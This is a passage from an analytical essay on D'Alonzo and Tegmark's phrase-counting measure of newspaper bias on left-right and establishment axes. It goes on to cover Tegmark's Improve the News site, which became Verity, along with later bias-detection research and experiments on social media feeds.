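| "unborn baby" | 10 → 5 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 20 |

All three newspapers print "unborn baby" ten times, but C has a quarter as many articles as A, so the phrase is four times as frequent in C. Suitable positions for the newspapers are −1 for A, 0 for B and +1 for C, and for the phrases −2 for "reproductive rights", −1 for "fetus", 0 for "abortion clinic" and +1 for "unborn baby". Each frequency in the table is then the phrase's frequency in B times 2 raised to the product of the phrase's and the newspaper's positions. For "reproductive rights", this gives 8 × 2² = 32 in A and 8 × 2⁻² = 2 in C.

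One axis therefore reproduces all twelve frequencies, though real data fit only roughly. The fit would be equally good with every sign reversed, so the arithmetic does not determine which end is the left.

### The two axes

The clearest left–right split appeared in coverage of Black Lives Matter. PJ Media, a right-wing site, used "riots" 0.97 times per article, while the *Times* used it 0.02 times. PJ Media also used "protests" twice as often as the *Times*, so the two outlets differ in their ratio of "riots" to "protests".

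A newspaper's position on Black Lives Matter predicts its position on abortion with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation is 0.85 for censorship by technology companies and 0.78 for both guns and immigration. These issues have little logical connection, and D'Alonzo and Tegmark attribute the pattern to the way politics bundles them together.

On military spending, however, CNN was right next to Fox News and the conservative *National Review*. Outlets such as *The Canary*, a left-wing British site, were at the other end. *The Canary* used "military industrial complex" 0.92 times per article and *The American Conservative* used it 0.27 times, while Fox and CNN almost never used it and preferred phrases such as "defense industry". D’Alonzo and Tegmark call this the establishment axis, because it separates outlets that tend to accept the claims of governments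 and large companies from outlets that challenge them.

The same split appeared for Venezuela, with a correlation of 0.90, and for Yemen and nuclear weapons, both at 0.75. Outlets critical of the establishment wrote "war on Yemen", while those close to it wrote "humanitarian crisis". In stories about police shootings, outlets close to the establishment more often used phrases such as "was shot dead", which leave out who fired. The result for nuclear weapons is weaker evidence than the others because that topic and military spending have exactly 45,802 articles each, so they are probably two phrase lists from one set of articles.

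D'Alonzo and Tegmark had two sets of newspaper positions for each topic, 56 in all. To combine them into a single map, they calculated how strongly the sets correlated with one another. The sets fell into two clusters, and a weighted average over the topics gave each newspaper an overall position on both axes. Readers of Improve the News can filter stories with a slider for each axis.

D'Alonzo and Tegmark compared their left–right placement of 44 outlets with ratings by AllSides, a news aggregator. AllSides combines blind reader surveys with reviews by its editors, and *Do You Think It's Biased?* (2021) describes the resulting ratings as subjective judgements. AllSides rated 12 of the 44 outlets as right or lean right. When D'Alonzo and Tegmark took the 12 rightmost outlets on their own map, the two classifications agreed on 40 of the 44, or 91%, well above the 60% or so expected from two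 random lists of 12. The comparison tests only whether the map can identify outlets on the right, not whether it can tell the left from the centre.

Agreement on the establishment axis was even higher, at 42 of 44 outlets (95%, compared with about 53% expected by chance), but the benchmark was worse. It came partly from Wikipedia's lists of alternative media and partly from a chart by Swiss Policy Research, an anonymous group whose work media scholars have called pseudoscientific. The group's ratings did not influence the positions on the map, so the agreement shows that both methods sort outlets similarly, but not that the group is right about what separates them. Swiss Policy Research's *The Media Navigator (2026)* cites Tegmark's algorithm as confirmation that the group's two dimensions are the most important ones.

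### Two claims from the interview

Tegmark told Wiblin that the establishment axis was "basically as significant" as the left–right axis. The published paper doesn't report how much of the variation each axis explains. In the preprint, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021) list how much each topic counts towards each axis. Of the 56 sets of positions, 25 belong mainly to the left–right axis and 31 to the establishment axis. These counts support Tegmark's claim, but they depend on which topics he and D'Alonzo chose. With fewer topics about foreign policy, fewer sets would probably have belonged mainly to the establishment axis.

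Readers cannot answer the question from the finished map either, because D'Alonzo and Tegmark rotated their chart of topics by 45 degrees to line up the two clusters with its axes. A 45-degree rotation splits the variation in the two leading directions equally between the new axes, however unequal it was before.

Tegmark also said that Fox News landed "right next to" *The New York Times* on the establishment axis for many topics. In its discussion of military spending, the paper places Fox next to CNN and *National Review* and does not mention the *Times*. His claim is plausible, since Swiss Policy Research also counts both Fox and the *Times* as establishment outlets. But he made it while discussing how the *Times* had pushed for the invasion of Iraq, and the articles analysed in the paper date from 2019 and 2020, so they cannot show how similar the two outlets were in 2003.

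### Is the measurement free of politics?

D'Alonzo and Tegmark conclude that "although news bias is inherently political, its measurement need not be." They have a good case up to a point. Nobody labeled "riots" as a right-wing word or Breitbart as a right-wing site for the program. They also put their counts and phrase lists online, so anyone who distrusts a phrase can remove it and repeat the calculation. A panel of raters is harder to check and can read much less. The Ad Fontes Media Bias Chart, for example, typically uses 15 to 20 items per outlet, according to *Inference of Media Bias and Content Quality Using Natural-Language Processing* (2022).

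People still choose the topics and screen the phrases. D'Alonzo and Tegmark reply that they only selected phrases and did not interpret them, and they hope to automate this step. This fairly answers the charge that they decided which newspapers were left-wing, but any axis they find can only come from the phrases they kept.

People also name the axes, which is easy for left and right but harder for the establishment axis, because the outside rating roughly tracks a newspaper's size. Small political outlets also tend to publish more commentary than large news organisations, so the axis may partly separate commentary from reporting. The Ad Fontes chart also has a second axis, but it stands for quality.

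A larger problem is that the map shows only how newspapers differ from one another. Tegmark's comparison with relativity fits this limitation, perhaps better than he intended. D'Alonzo and Tegmark define media bias as favouring or ignoring something in a way that deceives the reader, but counting phrases cannot detect deception. It cannot show whether "fetus" or "unborn baby" is the fairer term, and if every newspaper made the same mistake in the same words, the map would not change. *Bias or Diversity?* (2023) similarly points out that a difference in themes between headlines is not necessarily bias.

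The method also doesn't distinguish between using a phrase and endorsing it. D'Alonzo and Tegmark call this the nutpicking problem, after the habit of displaying an opponent's silliest statements. Deleting direct quotations and phrases that contain "said" or "told" reduces the problem. But right-wing outlets use the word "socialism" so often to attack it that *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, ended up on the right of the map.

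They suspect the same problem explains why Breitbart sits closer to the centre than Fox. They think its frequent mockery of "defund the police" pulls it towards left-wing newspapers that use the phrase approvingly. Their own figures make this doubtful. Breitbart used the phrase 0.19 times per article, Fox 0.08, the *Washington Post* 0.04 and the *Times* 0.02, so frequent use ought to push Breitbart to the right. They propose leaving out phrases whose meaning changes with the speaker, which would require a person or a better program to identify them.

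Finally, a newspaper's choice of subjects can look like slant. If one newspaper covers business and another covers sport, their vocabularies will differ even if their politics are identical. D'Alonzo and Tegmark split broad topics such as finance into narrower ones to reduce this effect, but admit that the process needs improvement.

### What later methods do better and worse

Research on media bias has grown quickly. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 3,140 papers from four years. Another review, which *ChunkyBERT* summarises, lists 17 classes of bias and compares 63 systems for detecting them. Bias can also be measured from photographs. Tegmark told Wiblin that another project worked "frighteningly well" at predicting a newspaper's leaning from how attractive or ugly Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton looked in its pictures.

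Counting phrases is a particularly bad way to detect what a newspaper leaves out. In *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, Rönnback, Emmery and Brighton (2025) criticise earlier work for focusing on wording and ignoring the events an outlet avoids. Their system covers several forms of bias and estimates the political leaning of hundreds of thousands of websites. However, it is trained on existing human ratings, so it lacks the independence that D'Alonzo and Tegmark wanted.

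*Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) records only which events an outlet covers or which sites it links to, not its wording. It can therefore separate the influence of an outlet's owner from that of its politics, which Tegmark's map cannot do. But it too needs someone to assign each outlet to a political category first.

In *Unraveling Media Perspectives*, Jähde, Weber and Buchkremer (2025) use language models to compare how newspapers cover the same topic over the same period. Their method looks at which events a newspaper covers, what it leaves out, and how positively or negatively it writes about the people and organisations involved. This captures much more than a list of phrases does. They accept that there is no neutral point from which to measure bias, and that language models trained on human writing inherit human biases. People still have to check that the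 topics the software finds make sense.

*FrIdéo* (Sobhy, 2026), which scores 30 French news outlets, addresses the nutpicking problem most directly. Part of the score is based on counting 35 politically loaded expressions in 568,906 articles, after checking each sentence for signs that the writer is keeping a distance from the expression, such as quotation marks or "so-called". On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the filter for quotation marks moved the communist newspaper *L'Humanité* from about −0.68 to −0.82, because the newspaper often quotes right-wing terms to criticise them. The gain would be smaller for D'Alonzo and Tegmark, who had already removed direct quotations. Mockery without quotation marks or a similar signal would still count as ordinary use.

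Sobhy also tested whether a language model could make the same distinction. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the simple rules scored 0.94 against the final labels and the language model scored 0.49. The comparison gives the rules an advantage because the labels follow the same definition and Sobhy settled the cases where the rules and the model disagreed. On those cases alone, the rules scored 0.78.

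This method requires more human judgement at the start. Sobhy picked the 35 expressions by hand, labelled each one left or right, and assumed a single political axis, so the method could not have discovered an establishment axis. But it can track a newspaper over time. The *Journal du Dimanche* scored −0.16 before businessman Vincent Bolloré's group installed a new editorial director in June 2023, +0.30 in the following six months, and +0.57 in the first half of 2024.

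## Improve the News and whether it can work

Tegmark studied media bias partly because he wanted to build a news site that gives readers more control over what they see. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he said that people rely on rules of thumb that suited the world they evolved in. A liking for sweet and fatty food helped when food was scarce but causes obesity now that food is cheap. Nobody planned that harm, but companies now use machine learning to find where people's rules of thumb work against their interests, and deliberately exploit them. Tegmark calls this being "hacked".

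News outlets earn money from clicks, and Tegmark said that mocking the other side gets the most clicks. When an outlet calls opponents of abortion "total nutcases" instead of explaining that they want to protect an unborn child, its readers come to think that people who disagree with them are insane. Tegmark also saw a political danger in social media. He said that most people under 30 get almost all their news there, so a few technology companies choose what they see. He said that taking over a country once required an invasion, but now someone who controls its information can do it by winning elections.

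Wiblin could not think of many times when an algorithm had exploited him and done him great harm, though he admitted that he used Twitter too much. Tegmark replied that a fit and successful podcast host is a poor sample, and that these tricks usually work only on people who don't notice them. That may be true, but it makes the theory that algorithms manipulate people hard to refute, because people who don't feel manipulated then count as evidence for it too.

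### How a story went through the site

Tegmark started Improve the News when COVID closed MIT. In the summer of 2020, undergraduates in his group trained software to sort news by topic. According to the Tegmark Group's *FAQ*, they used more than 1.4 million *New York Times* articles, which the newspaper's editors had labelled with 538 topics. At that stage the site had no ads and kept its costs down through "full automation".

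By May 2022 Improve the News also employed journalists. Bots downloaded about 5,000 articles a day from 100 newspapers, and software sorted them by topic and grouped those about the same event. Tegmark's example was the fine that Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, received for a lockdown party. The site had 52 articles about it, which readers could filter with the left–right and establishment sliders.

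The journalists wrote a summary for people who did not want to read 52 articles. It began with a list of facts, which the site defined as whatever newspapers across the political spectrum agreed on. *The Guardian* leans left and *The Times* of London is more sympathetic to Johnson's party, so if both reported something, it had probably happened. Tegmark compared this to hearing about a divorce from both spouses separately. Each side's narrative followed, written by a journalist who more or less agreed with it. Tegmark wanted these narratives to read like a polite explanation from a stranger in the next seat on a plane.

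Some stories also had a "nerd narrative", a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction site that Aguirre co-founded. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Metaculus put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April 2022 at 90%. The figure soon dropped to 80%, then 60%, 20%, 5% and 2%, and the city held. Anyone who saw only the first number would have been badly misled, but one miss does not make the forecasters unreliable, since one in ten events forecast at 90% should not happen. Tegmark said his team and Metaculus were also using past predictions to build trust scores for journalists, newspapers and politicians.

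### What counts as a fact

The agreement rule is a good filter for left–right slant, because opponents rarely have the same reason to get something wrong. It works less well when both sides rely on the same source. Suppose two newspapers each get a certain kind of detail wrong 10% of the time. If they check it separately, both will be wrong only about 1% of the time. If both copy it from the same news agency, both will be wrong 10% of the time, so their agreement is no more reliable than either report alone.

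The rule cannot remove a bias that all the large outlets share, which is the kind Tegmark considers hardest to notice. In early 2003, newspapers on the left and right widely reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Improve the News would probably have listed the claim as a fact. Tegmark likes to point out that physicists agreed on the wrong theory of gravity for centuries.

The site, now called Verity, uses a more careful definition. Its *FAQs* define a fact about an event as something that sources on opposite sides "of the relevant controversy" agree on. For a story about abortion, those sources could be CNN and Fox News. For a story about the war in Yemen, they could be a large newspaper and a small antiwar site. This helps, but an editor first has to notice the controversy, which is less likely when every large outlet shares the same bias.

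The rule can also exclude true claims. If an outlet insists that Donald Trump won the 2020 election, both sides no longer agree that Joe Biden won. Verity partly solves this by preferring primary sources, such as court filings. It reports as fact that a court or an official made a statement, without deciding whether the statement is true. Verity's *Glossary* adds that a primary source must have "no vested interest in the issue". The *FAQs* omit this condition, which few people directly involved in a political event could meet.

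### Would anybody read it?

Wiblin liked the site but doubted that many people would read it. He thought people enjoy cheering for one side and would find a balanced summary dry. Tegmark called this a convenient story for technology companies, which can blame their users just as tobacco companies blamed smokers. He cited the MIT psychologist David Rand, who he said had found that people are often interested in opposing views if someone presents them respectfully.

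Tegmark did not name a study, and an older About page from Verity describes the research more fully but gives no title either. It credits Rand's group with showing that people are less susceptible to fake news when they have easy access to a range of information and stop to deliberate. This resembles work that Rand published with the psychologist Gordon Pennycook in 2019 and with Pennycook and Bence Bago in 2020. They found that people who reason more analytically are better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones suit their politics, and that people believe fewer false headlines when they have time to think. These results are encouraging for anyone who offers readers accurate information, but they do not show that readers will seek out the other side's arguments, which is what Wiblin doubted.

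Wiblin also asked why sites that explain the other side respectfully don't make a lot of money, if people want them. Tegmark answered with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, impulsive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People click on clickbait impulsively, but they might choose better if they planned their news in advance, just as they buy healthier food when they don't shop hungry. This explains how people could want balanced news and still not click on it. It also supports much of Wiblin's point, because readers have to choose Improve the News deliberately while clickbait competes for the same few minutes.

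Wiblin next argued that people have little incentive to inform themselves about politics. If he buys a bad bike, he loses his money, but if he is wrong about Boris Johnson, nothing happens to him, because his single vote in a safe seat will not change the government. Economists call this rational ignorance. Tegmark replied that votes matter in the aggregate, and that Germans who voted for Hitler might have chosen differently with less biased information. (He said Hitler won an election, but the Nazis never won a majority in a free one.) Wiblin agreed about the aggregate and called it a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if everyone did the research, but nobody gains much by doing it alone. He acknowledged that people who care about society still have a reason to make the effort.

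Tegmark then set a more modest standard, saying that his resolution required him only to "do something" before he could complain, not to transform the world. He added that many people, including his colleagues at MIT, already read the news every day and do not need persuading to look for information, but never come across some of it. Wiblin's experience supports this a little, since browsing the site had made him curious about what non-interventionists thought of the war in Ukraine, a view he had hardly encountered.

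They also disagreed about omissions, which Tegmark considers a bigger problem than false statements. He thought machine learning could detect them easily. Wiblin objected that every article has to omit almost everything, so it is hard to say which omissions are mistakes. Tegmark answered that a glaring omission is like a gem in a forest, hard to find but easy to recognise. His example was an article that attacked wind turbines for killing birds. The article did not mention that windows kill 2,000 times as many birds, or that a fossil fuel lobby group had funded the article.

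The funding is a convincing example, since almost any reader would want to know about it. The comparison with windows is less clear, because turbines may kill different species, such as eagles, and an article about those species could reasonably leave windows out. Tegmark also said that cats kill 8,000 times as many birds as windows do, but he probably meant turbines, because otherwise cats would kill more birds each year than exist.

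### What later experiments found

Researchers have since tested parts of Tegmark's diagnosis on real feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues began by measuring what American users saw in 2020, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. News made up less than 7% of what the median user saw.

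The team then ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers for three months around the presidential election. Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources further down the feeds of a randomly selected group, so that these posts made up 36.2% of what the group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about enough to move a person from the 50th to the 55th percentile. Meta, which owns Facebook, took part in the research but could not block the results.

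This counts against the idea that changing the mix of sources will by itself make people less partisan. Participants who saw fewer like-minded posts also engaged at a higher rate with the ones they did see, which favours Wiblin too. But the experiment did not test what Improve the News offers, because the replacement posts came mostly from sources with no clear leaning. Few participants would have seen a large increase in careful arguments from their opponents.

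Another experiment during the same election showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of an algorithm's selection. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that it also produced no evidence of a change in polarization. They suspected that such changes to the feed were too diffuse, so they targeted hostile posts directly.

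In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds on X. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

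Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. These are large changes for one week, but the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, though the researchers found no such difference in the survey after the experiment.

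The experiment supports Tegmark's view that hostile posts turn people against each other, but gives less support to his view that hostility attracts clicks. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. Moving the hostile posts down the feed did not measurably reduce the time people spent on X or how often they shared posts. If that holds over longer periods, platforms could tone down their feeds without losing much engagement.

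Rand's group produced the most encouraging result for Tegmark. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* on 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. So people will listen to evidence against a belief they care about. But these people were taking part in a study, so it is again unclear whether they would have looked for the evidence themselves.

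None of these experiments shows whether control of a feed can decide an election. The Facebook volunteers' opinions of the candidates did not measurably change, but nobody was trying to push them towards one candidate.

### Government fact-checking

Wiblin also asked about fact-checking by the government. On 27 April 2022, shortly before the interview, the US Department of Homeland Security had announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Tegmark disliked the idea because he thought truth was too hard to establish for a committee to rule on it. If Galileo had tweeted that the Earth goes round the Sun, he said, Pope Urban VIII's fact-checkers would have flagged it. He also expected politicians and companies to put pressure on any fact-checker that the public trusted, as they do in regulatory capture.

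He added that governments can control opinion without shooting anybody. Officials in a communist country kept his mother-in-law out of teacher training because her background seemed too bourgeois. The physicist Alex Vilenkin lost his chance to do a doctorate in the Soviet Union after he didn't do quite what the government wanted. Tegmark said that small penalties like these are usually enough, and that his colleagues from China, Iran and Eastern Europe worried about the new board far more than his American friends did.

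More practically, Wiblin said that people who wanted the board to counter Trump's claims of a stolen election should remember that the next president would appoint its head. He thought Trump was the most likely winner in 2024, and Trump did win. Wiblin also argued that moving power from large companies to the federal government, which is even more powerful, could not solve a problem of concentrated power.

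These are good arguments against an official judge of truth, but the board was not one. Wiblin thought it might attach corrections to tweets, and Tegmark presumed it could do "quite a bit more than that". The department described it as an advisory group with no operational authority, meant to coordinate work its agencies were already doing. After three weeks of attacks, mostly from Republicans, the department paused the board, and its director, Nina Jankowicz, resigned. The department closed the board on 24 August, according to CNN's *DHS shuts down disinformation board months after its efforts were paused* (2022). An advisory panel had found "no need" for a separate board but considered the agencies' own work on disinformation critical. Jankowicz blamed an "information vacuum" about the board's purpose, which may also explain why Tegmark and Wiblin misjudged it.

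### From Improve the News to Verity

Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark founded a nonprofit, the Improve the News Foundation, in October 2020 to run the site. In 2023 the foundation moved the site to a new address and renamed it Verity, from the Latin for truth. In *Verity*, its winning entry for the 2026 Shorty Awards, the foundation explains that users had wanted more context and a clearer separation of fact from interpretation.

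Verity now collects articles from about 5,000 sources. AI groups them and drafts the stories, and human editors check and revise every draft before publication. In 2022 a sympathetic journalist wrote each narrative. AI now drafts the narratives too, and staff with different political views review the story. Using AI this way is much cheaper, but it relies on an editor to notice when a draft misrepresents a view that the editor may not hold.

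The sliders are the feature that has moved furthest from Tegmark's research. He and D'Alonzo tried to place newspapers on both axes without relying on anyone's opinion of them. Verity instead tells ChatGPT 4.1 to act as a "top-tier newspaper editor" and rate each outlet from 1 to 5 on each axis. Verity reports that this is more accurate than its previous method, which scored individual articles. But staff check the results against ratings from AllSides and Swiss Policy Research, so greater accuracy partly means closer agreement with existing opinions. Verity tells the model to base its rating on the outlet's articles, but a model given only a name would have to rely on what it learned in training, including what others have written about the outlet.

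AllSides has also rated Verity itself, scoring it −0.02 on a scale from −9 (left) to +9 (right) (AllSides, *Verity*). The score is the average of +0.28 from a blind survey of 859 people and −0.33 from a panel of six reviewers. Verity commissioned the survey, which AllSides' *Rating the Bias of Verity, Tangle, The Free Press* (2025) discloses but the award entry does not. AllSides sells such audits but not the "balance certification" that Verity received (AllSides, 2025). The rating is good evidence that Verity does not lean clearly left or right, but the score is so close to zero partly by luck, because two small errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

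The rating does not cover the pressure that Tegmark expected any trusted fact-checker to face. Verity's main donor is FLI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Tegmark is president of Verity's foundation and chair of FLI. Verity reports on AI, with separate narratives for "technoptimists" and "technoskeptics". There is no sign that FLI has influenced a story, but readers have the same reason to be careful as with any newspaper that covers its owner's interests.

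Wiblin was largely right about the audience. The award entry reports that website visitors grew 647%, from 93,200 in 2023, when Verity launched partway through the year, to 696,200 in 2025. But its total of 1.5 million visitors through the end of 2025 implies about 710,000 in 2024, and therefore no growth in 2025. The 2.6 million pageviews over the whole period average fewer than 3,000 a day. The entry also compares Verity's average visit of more than ten minutes with under two minutes at 105 large news sites, but each of those sites has over 10 million visitors a month.

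Money was not the obstacle, since the foundation took in $5.9 million in 2023, according to Lucido's *Improve the News Foundation*, a page in a database of American nonprofits. Verity reaches far more people through social media, where its posts had 31 million views in 2025 and its Facebook page had 588,686 followers by March 2026. Most of its audience therefore sees its posts in the kind of feed that Tegmark built the site to replace.

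Many stories still include Metaculus forecasts, according to *Verity*, a 2026 slide deck from the Improve the News Foundation. By then the site had also collected 2,991 claims by public figures so that readers can see whose predictions come true. The trust scores Tegmark described in 2022 are still listed as "coming soon".
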